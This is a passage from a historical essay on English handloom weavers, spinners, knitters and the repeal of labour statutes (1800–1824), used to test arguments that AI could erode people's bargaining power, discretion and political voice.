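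Power looms reached that speed only around 1820. Before then, a manufacturer could use the threat of the machine to push a weaver's pay down towards a labourer's, but he had little to gain from the machine once weavers earned no more than labourers. Allen estimates that this had happened by about 1817. The threat of the power loom might therefore explain some of the earlier fall in pay, but it can't easily explain how weavers came to earn less than labourers.

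Allen himself dates the weavers' golden age to as late as 1814, the start of their decline to after the battle of Waterloo in 1815, and their collapse to the 1820s, and he blames mainly cheap factory cloth. His dates differ from Wood's partly because he looks at a good male weaver working full time, and partly because he calculates income from the price of one kind of cloth, minus yarn and the manufacturer's costs. Pay also rose and fell sharply with the state of trade. The family near Colne that could earn 52 shillings in 1814 could earn only 34 a year later, a drop too sudden to be explained by a machine that was still spreading slowly.

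Allen argues that the weavers' high pay caused the power loom. A slow, unreliable machine is worth using only if the labour it saves is expensive. Because weavers were well paid between 1800 and 1814, Horrocks could sell a loom that was barely half as fast as a good weaver, and other inventors could improve it once it was in use. Without the boom, somebody would have had to pay for years of development before seeing any return, and he thinks the power loom might never have been invented.

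He supports this with the case of linen weaving in Ulster. Power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, but in the 1840s, when they had largely replaced handlooms for cotton in Britain, Ulster manufacturers still used hand weavers because their wages were so low. After the Famine of that decade killed many people and drove many others abroad, wages rose and the power loom spread quickly.

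Cunningham seems to argue the opposite, that weavers' low wages kept the power loom out. Both claims can be true, because high pay made it worth developing the machine, and once pay had fallen, few manufacturers had much reason to risk their money and popularity on buying it. But manufacturers sometimes considered reliable delivery as well as cost. Cunningham quotes a report on some fabrics that cost slightly more to weave by power, where the power-loom manufacturer still had an advantage because he could promise a delivery date. An employer of cottage weavers might not know within two or three weeks when he would get his cloth back. Such delays lower c in the formula because they make the machine a better alternative than it would be on running costs alone.

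Nobody disputes that the power loom mattered after about 1822. Richard Roberts patented a faster and better loom that year, and the number of factory weavers tripled from 15,000 in 1823 to 45,000 in 1824. Landes thought that by the mid-1820s a boy minding two looms could weave up to fifteen times as much as a man at home. Allen's figures for speeds and hours imply closer to three and a half times as much, which was still a large advantage. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* puts weavers' pay in east Lancashire at 5 to 8 shillings a week by 1826, during a financial crisis that left perhaps half to three quarters of them short of work or out of work.

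Overcrowding and bad trade probably did the most to weaken the weavers' bargaining power before 1820, and the power loom then removed any chance of recovery. But machinery also helped cause the overcrowding. Spinning machines created the boom that drew people into weaving, and many of the spinners they put out of work took up weaving too, adding to the competition.

### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He reversed his position in 1821, in a chapter added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He wrote that replacing people with machines was often very harmful to workers, and that their belief that it hurt them was "not founded on prejudice and error" but agreed with correct economic principles.

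His argument depends on the difference between a country's gross produce, which includes what goes to support workers, and its net produce, which is the profit and rent left over. He imagined a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays workers for the year. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000. The capitalist keeps £2,000 as profit and has £13,000 for the next year's wages.

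In Ricardo's example, a capitalist has half of his workers spend a year building a machine. By the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. He is exactly as rich as before and takes his usual £2,000 profit, but that leaves only £5,500 for the next year's wages, so well over half of the workers lose their jobs. With the machine, the remaining workers need to produce only £7,500 worth of goods a year to replace their wages and give him the same profit. Ricardo asked why the capitalist should care whether the gross produce is £3,000, £10,000 or £15,000 if his own income is no smaller.

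This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. The owner's income no longer depends on how many people his business supports, so he has no financial reason to support them.

Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He admitted that he had assumed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, whereas real machines came into use gradually and were mostly paid for with new savings. He thought cheaper goods would let capitalists save more and, in time, use those savings to employ more people. He still expected the demand for labour to grow more slowly than capital.

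His fellow economist J. R. McCulloch was more optimistic. He argued in 1821 that machines make goods cheaper, so people buy more of them, and producers then need the displaced workers again (*J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*, 2019). This had worked for cotton spinning, where cheap yarn created so much work for weavers. It worked badly for weaving, because the next stage of production already had enough workers. Acemoglu and Johnson add that clothing was a small part of what families spent, so cheaper cloth left them with little extra to spend on other things.

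Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the weavers' troubles changed Ricardo's mind. In 1819, the year soldiers attacked a reform meeting in Manchester, he joined a parliamentary committee on poor relief, and he could hardly have missed the weavers' complaints. They concede that nobody has found a particular moment when he changed his mind. Ricardo's chapter doesn't mention weavers, and its argument is about the money available for wages, not competition from newcomers.

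Another passage in the chapter fits the weavers better. Ricardo observed that soldiers and sailors discharged at the end of a war compete with everyone else for work and drive down wages. In Allen's account, the weavers' fortunes began to decline just after Waterloo. Ricardo also wrote that machinery and labour were "in constant competition", and that employers often could not use a machine until wages rose. In a letter of June 1821, which Acemoglu and Johnson quote, he considered a much more extreme case than the weavers'. He wrote that nobody would hire workers at all if machines could do everything that workers did.

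### Needed together, replaceable one by one

The dependence premise fails in its simplest form. In 1813 Britain's cotton industry could not have survived without its 212,000 handloom weavers, who outnumbered factory weavers by about seventy to one. Employers nevertheless paid them less and less, because each merchant bargained with one family at a time and could give the yarn to another family if the first refused.

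A narrower version of the claim holds. Employers treated weavers well while they were hard to replace and badly once they weren't. The formula includes c, the cost of doing without a particular worker, but not the total amount of work an industry needs. Weavers could have turned that need into leverage only by withholding their work together. They struck in 1808 and 1818, and they petitioned for a minimum wage that would have stopped them from undercutting one another, but Parliament refused it.

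Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence as AI takes over their work. The weavers' history suggests that this could happen while the economy still needs most people, since the weavers lost most of their bargaining power while machines did less than a tenth of the weaving. AI could also weaken the bargaining power of workers in jobs it cannot do, if the people it displaces crowd into those jobs as the spinners crowded into weaving.

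The handloom weavers' outside options improved, at least for the young, as factory work of all kinds expanded in the cotton districts from the 1820s. Bythell found that few weavers left the trade before then. Wages in the country as a whole took longer to rise. By 1850 only 40,000 cotton handloom weavers remained, and by 1862 there were 3,000.

In the meantime, low pay kept many of them at work. A government investigator named Hickson saw 620 power looms in a single room of a factory at Mottram, near Manchester. In a report published in 1840, which Cunningham quotes, he wrote that he was surprised to find nearly as many cotton handlooms in use as ever. His information was probably out of date, since Wood's figures show that the number of weavers had fallen to 135,000 by 1839. But part of Cunningham's explanation is convincing. For some goods, such as the striped and checked cloth made for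 export, weavers' wages were so low that a machine would not have been profitable.

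## Control over the work itself

Cheap labour kept some handlooms in use, but weavers also had a reason besides pay to stay at them. A weaver working in his own cottage decided when to start and stop, and what else to do in between. The discretion premise is about this kind of freedom, which is separate from pay because a person can lose it even as their wages rise.

### The weaver's week

*Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism* (Thompson, 1967) describes cottage work as "task-orientation". People worked until the job was done, so the length of the day varied with the job, and they mixed work with talk and household chores. An employer who pays for hours has more reason to care how workers use their time than one who pays for finished cloth.

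The diary of Cornelius Ashworth, who farmed and wove near Halifax, describes such a life in 1782 and 1783. On a rainy day he might weave eight or nine yards. One day in October he worked outdoors until three, wove two yards before sunset and mended his coat in the evening. In January his cow calved and needed looking after, and the next day he walked to Halifax to buy medicine for her. He also attended a Baptist meeting and a public hanging. Ashworth had land and a cow to help support him, so he was freer than a cotton weaver who depended entirely on weaving.

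Workers in many trades took Monday off, a custom they called Saint Monday, and made up the time at the end of the week. In the Staffordshire potteries of the 1830s and 1840s, skilled men on piece rates spent much of Monday and Tuesday drinking, then worked fourteen or even sixteen hours a day from Wednesday to Saturday. The children they employed had to work those long days too, so the potters' freedom to set their own hours was partly power over their assistants.

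The threshing machine took away farm labourers' winter wages, but they had always had much less control over their time than weavers. Stephen Duck, an eighteenth-century thresher and poet, complained that threshers could not rest even when the farmer was out of sight, because he would notice when the flails went quiet. The farmer also counted the bushels and accused the men of idling.

### Under the factory bell

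During an 1818 strike in Manchester, a writer who signed himself "A Journeyman Cotton Spinner" published an address to the public, which Thompson reprints at length. He wrote that spinners worked from five in the morning until eight or nine at night, locked into hot rooms, with three-quarters of an hour for dinner. Anyone a few minutes late lost a quarter of a day's pay.

Leaving was hard too, because the factory owners had agreed not to hire workers who had quit. According to the address, the agreement began at Stockport in 1802 and spread to all the large employers for miles around Manchester. Parish officers refused relief to men who had quit and threatened them with prison if they did not support their families. The spinner also believed that most masters kept wages low partly to keep their workers "indigent and spiritless". He was writing to win support for a strike, so his account of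 the masters' motives calls for more caution than his account of the hours.

Weavers had good reason to avoid such places. Acemoglu and Johnson quote Thompson as saying that people resisted the power-loom sheds "until poverty broke down all defences". At home, a family could work around the loom together, talk or sing, and eat when they chose. In Thompson's view, a weaver who entered a mill stopped being his own man, however poor, and became a servant or a "hand". Hobsbawm argued in a later book that tens of thousands of weavers accepted starvation wages because they found the new industrial life intolerable.

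In 1820, a weaver who worked at home earned about 25 pence a week less than the average factory worker, a difference of a fifth of the factory wage. That difference would roughly measure how much he valued his independence if he could have had an average factory job, but few weavers really had that choice. Records of weavers who turned down a particular job at a known wage would be much better evidence than the large number who stayed at home.

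Weavers were also losing this independence, as falling piece rates kept them at the loom for longer even without an overseer. They could still choose when to eat dinner, but they could hardly afford to keep Saint Monday, the custom of taking Mondays off.

### Marglin's thesis and the slow power loom

The economist Stephen Marglin argued in 1974 that discipline was a large part of what made factories profitable. Another possibility is that it was an unpleasant side effect of machinery that had to be in one building. *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up* (Berg 1988) sets out Marglin's argument and Landes's reply.

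Marglin began with the merchant's lack of control over cottage workers, some of whom kept back part of his materials. An owner who gathered the same people under one roof, with the same tools, could make them work longer and more steadily and could watch the materials. He would get more cloth from each worker without any better technique. Marglin pointed to factories that used much the same methods as cottages, such as workshops full of jennies or handlooms. He concluded that owners could profit from a factory even if it did not produce more from the same materials and effort.

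Landes agreed that owners wanted more control, but he did not think this was enough to explain the rise of the factory. Cottage production was so cheap that only powered machines could undercut it. He argued that owners had long wanted discipline but did not get factories until they had the machines and engines.

William Horrocks's power loom of 1803 is a good test because it was slower than a handloom weaver. Allen gives three reasons why it could still make money. A factory could run it for twelve to fourteen hours a day, the women who worked it earned less than handloom weavers, and a new machine for dressing the yarn (stiffening it with flour paste) saved so much preparation that one weaver and an assistant could mind two looms. We can estimate how much the long day mattered from Allen's figures for speed and hours, assuming a six-day week at the factory.

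| | Picks a minute | Hours a week | Picks a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good handloom weaver | 65 | 47.5 | 185,000 |
| Two Horrocks looms, handloom weaver's hours | 70 | 47.5 | 200,000 |
| Two Horrocks looms, twelve-hour factory day | 70 | 72 | 302,000 |

At the handloom weaver's own hours, two power looms would have woven only 8 percent more than he did, and a manufacturer would have had to pay for the looms, the engine and the building. The factory day raised their lead to 63 percent. Even then, the weaver and assistant who minded the two looms produced less cloth per person than a good handloom weaver, so their low wages mattered as well. (He often had help too, since his children might wind the bobbins.)

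Allen says this may be an example of Marglin's thesis. The long hours fit the thesis well. The low wages fit it less directly, because hiring cheaper people is not the same as controlling them. However, Acemoglu and Johnson note that employers also found women and children easier to control. The dressing machine supports Landes, because it saved labour by technical means.

Discipline helps to explain how manufacturers could use a poor power loom at a profit in 1803, but they needed discipline much less once the loom improved. By 1836 power looms averaged about 100 picks a minute, so a single loom running for only 47.5 hours a week would have woven 50% more than a good weaver at home.

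Berg criticizes both men, and thinks Marglin pays too little attention to the machine itself as a means of control. An overseer has to keep urging people on, whereas a steam-driven machine sets the pace for whoever minds it. An old potter quoted by Thompson blamed his trade's irregular habits on its lack of machinery. He thought that if a steam engine had started every Monday at six, the potters would have learned to start with it. In 1853 and 1854 the potters' employers had the courts fine or jail workers for neglecting their work, but an official report still noted Saint Monday in the potteries in 1863.

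Landes, on the other hand, thought the new machines naturally belonged in factories. Berg's counterexample is Arkwright's water frame, a spinning machine that a person could turn by hand in a cottage. Arkwright and his partners licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, which made sense only in a water-powered mill. One historian she quotes suspects that they wanted to stop people from copying the machine at home. If so, the owners' wish to control the invention helped determine where people worked with it.

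Whether machines took away the discretion of the people who used them depended partly on who owned the machines and on what terms. Some small clothiers in Yorkshire ran mills co-operatively, which let them use machinery without working for a master, and ribbon weavers in Coventry set up what Berg calls cottage factories.

### Frames for rent

Employers could control framework knitters without watching them. A knitter who rented a frame worked at home and set his own hours. But he still owed rent if he stopped work to hold out for a better price, so he ran up a debt to the employer he was bargaining with. He also risked losing the frame, and without it he couldn't knit for anyone else.

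In the 1814 letter that Hobsbawm quotes, the Nottingham town clerk concluded that knitters who owned their frames could simply strike, but that the most effective weapon against firms that rented frames out was probably the old tactic of breaking the frames. The machine and the work were the same in both cases, so the choice of tactic depended on who owned the frame.

Debt had a similar effect in other trades. Berg says that many outworkers were free in theory to buy materials and sell goods wherever they liked, but in practice owed money to one master and had to work for him. Besides ownership and debt, she stresses the supply of labour. It was limited in the West Riding of Yorkshire, where small clothiers stayed independent well into the nineteenth century. The East Midlands had so many knitters that employers could treat them harshly.

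A knitter who rented his frame could therefore still decide how to do the work, but he had lost most of his say in whether to do it. This matters for the premise because a person can have a good deal of everyday freedom and still be unable to refuse work.

### A machine meant to end the spinners' power

Cotton spinners kept much of their control for decades after employers bought a machine intended to take it away. They already worked the mule, a long machine whose moving carriage held hundreds of spindles. As the carriage rolled out, it stretched and twisted the cotton, and as it rolled back, the spindles wound up the yarn. By the 1790s water or steam could drive the carriage out, but the spinner still had to push it back while adjusting the speed of the spindles and guiding a wire that laid the yarn evenly. This took strength and skill, so a mill could not easily replace a spinner who refused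 to work.

That did not always win strikes. The Combination Laws banned unions until 1824, and Cuca's *Industrial Change and the Progress of Labor in the English Cotton Industry* calls the cotton workers' strikes under those laws dismal failures. But strikes were costly for mill owners, and after another dispute some of them asked Richard Roberts, the engineer who had improved the power loom, for a mule that would do the whole cycle by itself. He patented a self-acting mule in 1825 and a better version in 1830. Andrew Ure, a chemist and factory enthusiast, promoted the machine in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835) as a way to restore order among the workers and make them docile.

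In a 1979 article on the self-acting mule, the economic historian William Lazonick found that Ure's prediction did not come true. Mills adopted the machine slowly, from about the mid-1830s, and it was less automatic than its name suggests. Somebody still had to adjust it, watch the quality of the yarn and see that broken threads were joined. More importantly, it needed a team. The spinner, now called a minder, recruited and supervised assistants called piecers, who joined the broken threads, and he paid them out of his own piece-rate earnings.

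Employers could have put cheaper workers on the new machines under salaried overseers. Most kept the minder because he already did the overseer's job and earned more when his piecers worked faster. The machine had taken over much of the manual skill that once made spinners hard to replace, but the minders remained useful as supervisors, and strong unions later helped them defend that position.

The unions negotiated wage lists, detailed tables of piece rates for different kinds of yarn and machine. *Growth, Profits and Technological Choice* (Procter and Toms, 2000) summarizes Lazonick's view that the lists gave workers real power over employers in the late nineteenth century. The lists also helped employers by discouraging rival firms from competing through wage and price cuts, and by making it less likely that workers would slow down together. Employers could also get around the lists by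 buying inferior cotton. The thread then broke more often, so spinners had to do more work for the same piece rate, a practice known as "bad spinning".

Procter and Toms doubt that the spinners did very well out of this. From 1896 to 1914, cotton firms were more profitable than the rest of the economy, while cotton workers' real wages rose more slowly than other workers'. An agreement made at Brooklands in 1893, after a long lockout, let wages change only once a year, by no more than 5 percent, which held them back when profits soared. In June 1907, at the height of a boom, workers got a 5 percent raise, and by July 1908 employers were pressing for a cut.

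The minders kept an unusual degree of control over their work, but their pay lagged behind. A handloom weaver who could get a factory job faced roughly the reverse, better pay in exchange for less control. The piecers worked at the same machines as the minders but had neither advantage. They took orders from the minder and lived on what he paid them.

Lazonick disagrees with Procter and Toms about how much power the minders had. Lazonick thought that their entrenched position made it harder for employers to introduce newer machinery, especially ring spinning, which produced yarn continuously and needed no mule spinner. Procter and Toms reply that employers were making good profits with mules and had little reason to change. If they are right, employers tolerated the minders' control partly because it reduced profits so little, and a serious attempt to remove it might have succeeded.

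Ure's prediction about the self-acting mule failed, but it is still a useful warning about machines that owners buy to remove workers' leverage. He was promoting the mule, and he described what employers hoped it would do. In practice, it removed one source of the spinners' leverage but left another. An AI system that could both do and supervise the work would not leave people a similar role.

### Officials who can refuse

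Kulveit and colleagues are concerned more with the officials, judges and soldiers who carry out a government's orders than with mills. The Swing riots show the discretion such officials can have. In 1830 the government expected local magistrates to protect threshing machines, but many recommended that farmers stop using them. Lord Melbourne, the minister responsible for public order, had to send the magistrates a circular, quoted by Hobsbawm, in which he insisted that machines were as entitled to legal protection as any other property.

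Melbourne could not police every parish from London, so he needed the magistrates, who had room to judge for themselves what would keep the peace. Some probably sympathized with the labourers and some were frightened of them, so they did not always act from conscience. Still, a policy could fail if enough of the people who had to enforce it thought it unwise.

AI could remove this check by replacing the officials, as automated security forces might replace soldiers. It could also weaken the check even if the officials kept their jobs. Suppose an AI system recommends which applicants should receive a benefit, and an official must approve each decision. If agreeing takes one click but disagreeing requires a written explanation and puts the official behind on a daily target, she has a strong incentive to agree. Like the knitter with a rented frame, she is free to refuse, but each refusal puts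 her at a disadvantage.

A low rate of disagreement would not prove that this had happened. If a system makes 100 recommendations, two of them wrong, and an official overrules both, the rate is 2 percent. The rate is also 2 percent if ten are wrong and the official overrules only two of those, letting eight mistakes through. To tell these situations apart, researchers would have to know the right answers, perhaps by planting errors. They could also ask other officials to decide the same cases without seeing the recommendations, which would show how much the system was changing people's decisions.

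Monitoring can reduce workers' discretion without taking any decision away from them. Acemoglu and Johnson cite the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, who warned in 1988 that digital technology would let employers watch their staff more closely. In 2024 they wrote that employers were already using technology to drive workers harder, in some cases so hard that the workers cut corners on safety, and they expected AI to make close surveillance possible in many more kinds of work. They allow that some monitoring protects employees, for example from harassment, but point out that monitoring can also shift income from workers to firms by weakening workers' bargaining position, much as Marglin thought the factory did.

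The farmer in Duck's poem could hear a flail stop, but he could not tell from the sound why the man had stopped or what he was saying to his neighbour. Software that records messages, keystrokes and decisions can give an employer or a government much more of this information. In 1830 magistrates could quietly advise a farmer to put his machine away, and the government in London might learn of it weeks later or never. Officials have much less room for such discretion when their superiors can see every departure from a recommendation the same day.

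Figures from routine work would poorly predict how people would behave in the cases that worry Kulveit and colleagues most. An official who has approved thousands of ordinary recommendations for good reasons may still refuse to help cancel an election, and a soldier who has obeyed every order for twenty years may refuse to fire on a crowd. Such refusals are rare, so a government that had replaced these people with AI might not notice the loss until it gave an order they would have refused.

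## Legal protection and political voice

Old statutes protected many craftsmen by limiting who could do their work, requiring magistrates to set their pay and, in the woollen trade, restricting what machinery a master could use. Between 1803 and 1814 Parliament removed most of these protections by ordinary legislation, after accepting workers' petitions and hearing their witnesses. That makes it the closest match in the history of machine breaking to people losing influence without open conflict.

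The formal voice premise is that laws and votes do less for people once institutions stop depending on those people. These repeals support it only if Parliament acted because it or the employers needed the workers less.

### What the old laws gave workers

The most important legal protection was the Statute of Artificers of 1563, which lawyers called "the 5th of Elizabeth". It required seven years' apprenticeship before anyone could practise a trade. *The decline of apprenticeship* (Snell, 2012) adds that it fixed the number of apprentices in many trades and kept the profitable ones for the children of masters and people with some property. The statute did not mainly protect the poor, but it gave a man who had served his apprenticeship a legal means of keeping out newcomers who would work for lower wages. Such newcomers did great damage to the handloom weavers.

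The statute also required magistrates to set wages every Easter, and penalized those who refused. James Moher, in a chapter of *British Trade Unionism 1750-1850* (Rule 1988), writes that magistrates across the country did this for a century or more, but only occasionally after that. Workers continued to regard wage-setting by magistrates as a right. Other clauses imposed obligations on workers. Gravenor Henson, the framework knitters' leader, told a Commons committee in 1824 that employers had brought very few successful cases under the laws against unions, but hundreds against men who left work unfinished.

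The woollen trade had further statutes from the 1550s. One banned gig mills, and another limited the number of looms a person could keep outside the towns. Croppers said the ban covered the gig mills of their own day, while clothiers said the modern gig mill was a different machine.

By 1800 the courts had weakened the apprenticeship rules considerably. The statute applied only to trades that existed in 1563, and judges made some odd distinctions. They held that it covered fruiterers but not gardeners, whose work they said needed no skill. When coach-makers were prosecuted as wheel-makers, Lord Ellenborough ruled in their favour on the grounds that coaches could not have existed when the statute was passed, since Queen Elizabeth had gone to Parliament on horseback.

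### A ban on unions with no wage-setting

Earlier Acts against unions in particular trades usually gave workers something in return. When London's master tailors asked Parliament to suppress their journeymen's union in 1721, Parliament banned agreements on pay and hours but also made the masters pay rates that magistrates could adjust. Moher finds that the journeymen applied to the magistrates many times over the next few decades and won better pay and hours.

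The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 dropped this exchange. Their model was a 1796 Act against papermakers' unions. The master papermakers had asked for wage-setting as well, but some of the larger firms objected to paying uniform rates, and the wage clauses were removed. Under the general Act of 1799, a single magistrate could imprison a worker for up to three months, on the testimony of one witness, for combining to raise wages or shorten hours.

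Petitions against the Combination Act of 1799 arrived from all over the country, especially from around Liverpool, where many craftsmen could vote. Liverpool's two MPs secured an inquiry. The 1800 Act required two magistrates for a conviction and added a limited form of arbitration, but it kept the ban on workers' combinations.

Marxists Internet Archive's *The Combination Act of 1800* attributes the Combination Acts to fear of Jacobinism, the politics of the French Revolution. Moher thinks the government was more concerned with strikes, since it had just passed a separate law against political societies. Historians also disagree about how much the Acts mattered. In 1927 Dorothy George called them "a very negligible instrument of oppression", and Moher agrees that employers seldom used them. Unions disguised themselves as sickness clubs, and some masters were afraid of their workers. But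 in 1802 a London magistrate who had been sent to Wiltshire jailed six men under the 1800 Act, hoping to make the shearmen inform on one another. Rule argues that George's verdict needs revising, partly because the Acts encouraged judges to convict unionists under the older law of conspiracy.

### From the woollen statutes to the knitters' bill

Workers had little say in any of this. By the usual estimates, only about one man in ten could vote before the reform of 1832, though those without a vote could petition. Manchester, Leeds and Birmingham had no MPs of their own.

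Parliament repealed the woollen statutes first. When work was short, weavers who had served apprenticeships tried to enforce the apprenticeship rule against those who had not. One clothier told a parliamentary inquiry that enforcement would put nine-tenths of weavers out of work, and that a youth could learn to weave in a year. As Cunningham recounts in *The Industrial Revolution*, Parliament suspended the rule for the woollen trade in 1803, renewed the suspension, and repealed the rule in 1809. The same repeal removed the old restrictions on machinery.

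Cotton weavers asked for a new protection, a minimum wage, and more than 130,000 people signed a petition for it in 1807, according to Spartacus Educational. George Rose, a minister at the Board of Trade, brought the matter to the Commons on 19 May 1808. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said that he doubted the principle but was acting for the weavers, and that their employers consented.

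Some manufacturers certainly supported a legal minimum wage. Cunningham quotes a witness who said that the smaller manufacturers in his town had generally petitioned for it and that very few people objected. A minimum would have protected them from rivals who cut their prices by cutting wages. Sir Robert Peel, a large cotton manufacturer and father of the later prime minister, replied that the support was very limited.

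The objections were mostly economic. Davies Giddy, an MP who regularly opposed such bills, argued that excessive wages had once drawn too many people into weaving, and that a legal minimum would attract still more. Spencer Perceval, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, said that a minimum wage would create no extra work and that masters would keep only their best weavers. Peel blamed the closure of foreign markets. Giddy's diagnosis was good, since overcrowding probably did more than machinery to lower weavers' pay at that time, but he offered no remedy. Rose withdrew the proposal without a vote. That month 15,000 weavers met in Manchester to demand the minimum wage, and soldiers killed one of them.

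The weavers petitioned again in February 1809. Giddy moved to dismiss the petition at once because he thought it kindest to end the weavers' hopes. According to Hansard's report for 24 February, Perceval agreed that Parliament could not possibly grant the request, but defended the right of every class of subject to petition. The House left the petition "on the table", and nothing came of it.

In 1812, after a winter of frame breaking, the framework knitters collected signatures across Nottinghamshire and sent delegates to lobby for a bill to regulate their trade. Henson wrote home that they had only "Dr Smith's Disciples" to contend with, meaning followers of the economist Adam Smith. In Randall's account, the bill lost most of its substance before the Lords rejected it in July. Lord Sidmouth, the home secretary, hoped that nobody would send them a bill based on such a principle again. Continuing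 violence in the county had helped the hosiers' case against the bill, and the same Parliament had already made frame breaking a capital crime.

### The end of the 1563 statute

Parliament repealed the wage clauses in 1813, although English magistrates had largely stopped setting wages by then. Rule suspects that the reason lay in Scotland, where artisans and miners still asked magistrates to fix their pay. When employers ignored the rates, organized workers took them to Scotland's highest civil court, and the judges had to deal with people who had illegally combined to obtain what the law promised them. Cunningham connects the end of wage regulation with the weavers' great strike of 1813, which ended with strikers in gaol.

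The apprenticeship rules followed a year later. In 1813 workers petitioned Parliament to extend them to every trade, with a fine of £50 a month for breaking them. Rose, who had introduced the bill that repealed the rules for the woollen trade, warned the petitioners to expect disappointment but agreed to chair a committee. Their evidence changed his mind. He told the Commons in April 1814 that they had made "a very strong case indeed" and that few other members had bothered to attend.

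In 1814 Parliament repealed the penalties for working without an apprenticeship, despite petitions to keep them. Serjeant Onslow, a barrister and MP, introduced the bill. According to Hansard for 27 April, Peter Moore told the House that he had presented petitions with 300,000 signatures in favour of the existing law, against no more than 2,000 on the other side. William Smith, the member for Norwich, discounted the signatures, saying that he would not have been surprised by twice as many when people went round the country telling workers that their privileges were under attack. The repeal became law on 18 July as the *Apprentices Act 1814*.

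Some craftsmen did have votes. In certain old boroughs, a man who completed an apprenticeship could become a freeman, and freemen elected the town's MPs. Two speakers worried that fewer apprenticeships would mean fewer voters, and Onslow said he had put in a clause to protect the towns' privileges. Moore, who sat for one of these boroughs, Coventry, spoke for the men who had elected him. Smith had presented a petition against the bill from Norwich and supposed that many of the signers were his constituents, but he said he would still consider the bill on its merits. Working voters could get an MP to speak for them, but there were too few of these boroughs for them to win a vote in the House.

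### The case for free trade in labour

Onslow and his supporters had some good arguments. Most people then working in the trades, he said, had never served a legal apprenticeship, and he wanted to protect them. Many were women. Birmingham's buckle trade had collapsed within living memory, and if anyone had enforced the statute, thousands of buckle-makers would have had to starve or live on parish relief. Now peace with France was about to end the demand for muskets, and they argued that gunmakers should not have to sit idle because they lacked seven years' training in another trade.

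A serious objection to protecting trades one at a time is that a rule saving one worker's job can shut out another who has just lost his to a machine. In the bargaining formula used for the handloom weavers, such a rule raises the employer's cost of replacing workers inside the trade but lowers everyone else's outside option.

Both sides appealed to property. An MP unnamed in Hansard's report of the second reading said that the law took from a poor man the only property he had, "his genius and industry". When Onslow introduced the bill, Rose had argued that men who had paid to learn a trade, knowing that the law reserved it for them, were entitled to rely on that law. George Phillips, MP for Ilchester, made a very different argument from Onslow, who was concerned for the unapprenticed. Phillips thought that master manufacturers were best able to make rules for trade, and that Arkwright's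 machinery would have been lost if Parliament had applied the statute everywhere.

Parliament also applied the principle unevenly. Workers could now enter any trade, but agreeing among themselves on a price for their labour was still a crime. Parliament debated the corn laws in the same sitting as Onslow's bill, and in 1815 it restricted imports of foreign grain, which kept up farmers' prices and landowners' rents. In a later debate on the *Hand-loom Weavers*, an MP pointed out that the weavers wanted only the same protection that landowners, farmers and manufacturers enjoyed, and were not asking for anyone to lose it.

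### The silk weavers of Spitalfields

The silk weavers of east London had wages set by law for half a century. In April 1773, after years of violent disputes, they gathered at Moorfields, and the local magistrates persuaded them to go home by promising a lasting settlement. Past Tense's *Today in London's radical history* (2016) sets out the terms of the Act that followed. Magistrates would set piece rates for London and Middlesex. Employers who broke them faced a £50 fine, and journeymen who demanded more also faced punishment. No weaver could have more than two apprentices at a time. A second Act, in 1792, covered cloth that mixed silk with other materials.

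The best evidence that the law held wages up comes from its opponents. London employers complained that manufacturers outside the district could get the same work done at much lower rates. The weavers agreed with them on this point. Hansard summarizes a petition of May 1823 in which the journeymen said that they had benefited greatly from the law, and that the local poor rate, a property tax that paid for relief, was only three shillings in the pound and would rise if Parliament repealed the Acts.

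The harms are harder to measure. According to Mises Daily, whose publisher opposes wage regulation on principle, an 1822 pamphlet argued that the Acts caused unemployment and were driving the trade elsewhere. Employers also objected that they had to pay the same for good and bad work. In slack times they could not keep a man on at a lower rate, so he lost his work entirely. The law thus probably protected employed London weavers partly at the expense of unemployed ones. Silk weaving did grow in the provinces, though London's high rents would have pushed some of it out anyway.

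It also helped that power looms could not yet weave fine silk well. A piece rate set by law stops weavers from undercutting one another, which was the cotton weavers' main problem before 1820, but it does not stop manufacturers from using machines to undercut them all.

Ricardo, by then an MP, opposed any delay in repeal, and Parliament abolished the Acts in 1824. Two years later it lifted its long-standing ban on French silks, so nobody can say how much of the weavers' later hardship came from losing the legal rates.

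The repeal of the Spitalfields Acts helped to end the Combination Acts. In June 1823 Edward Ellice, who also sat for Coventry, said that if the government was going to press the silk bill, it should agree to an inquiry into the laws against unions. Hansard records that William Huskisson, the minister in charge, was willing. The committee that followed wanted masters and workmen to have "perfect freedom" to use their capital or labour as they thought best. Parliament legalized unions in 1824, though it narrowed their rights the next year.

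### Why Parliament withdrew the protection

Parliament refused the cotton weavers a minimum wage while their numbers were still growing and power looms did less than 2 percent of the weaving. This timing suggests that employers' declining need for workers does not explain these decisions.

An even earlier precedent dates from thirty years before Cartwright built a power loom. In 1756 Gloucestershire's woollen weavers obtained an Act under which magistrates published a list of piece rates. The clothiers refused to pay these rates and asked Parliament to let competition settle wages. A Commons committee agreed that fixing wages was impracticable and harmful.

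Parliament had become less willing to protect workers by law by the 1800s. Cunningham points out that it received a minimum-wage bill sympathetically in 1795. When Samuel Whitbread proposed one for farm labourers again in 1800, the prime minister, William Pitt, objected to interfering with what ought "to take its natural course". Cunningham thinks economic doctrine also led to the repeal of 1814, because members believed in it so completely that no evidence could have changed their minds.

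Employers' interests also mattered, and often determined when the law changed. Moher finds that engineering firms led the 1814 campaign against the apprenticeship law. They had set up works with a finer division of labour and were filling them with semi-skilled men, which the law hindered. But employers disagreed. More than 7,000 master and journeyman carpenters and joiners petitioned together to keep the law. Manufacturers in Coventry wanted Parliament to make it effective, while some in Bristol wanted its penalties removed.

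It is hard to tell whether people sincerely believe a theory that serves their interests. The repeal of the Combination Acts is some evidence of sincerity, since Parliament gave workers a freedom that many employers soon wanted to take away. But the engineering employers who supported repeal told the 1824 committee that they had already "broke the neck of all combinations" and no longer needed the law.

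Machinery had a clearer role in the woollen trade, but workers there lost legal protection before the machines spread, which does not fit the premise. The old statutes obstructed the use of the gig mill, and clothiers wanted them repealed so that they could use it safely. Randall dates the wider use of shearing frames in Yorkshire from 1809, the year of the repeal. The loss of legal protection helped to make the croppers replaceable.

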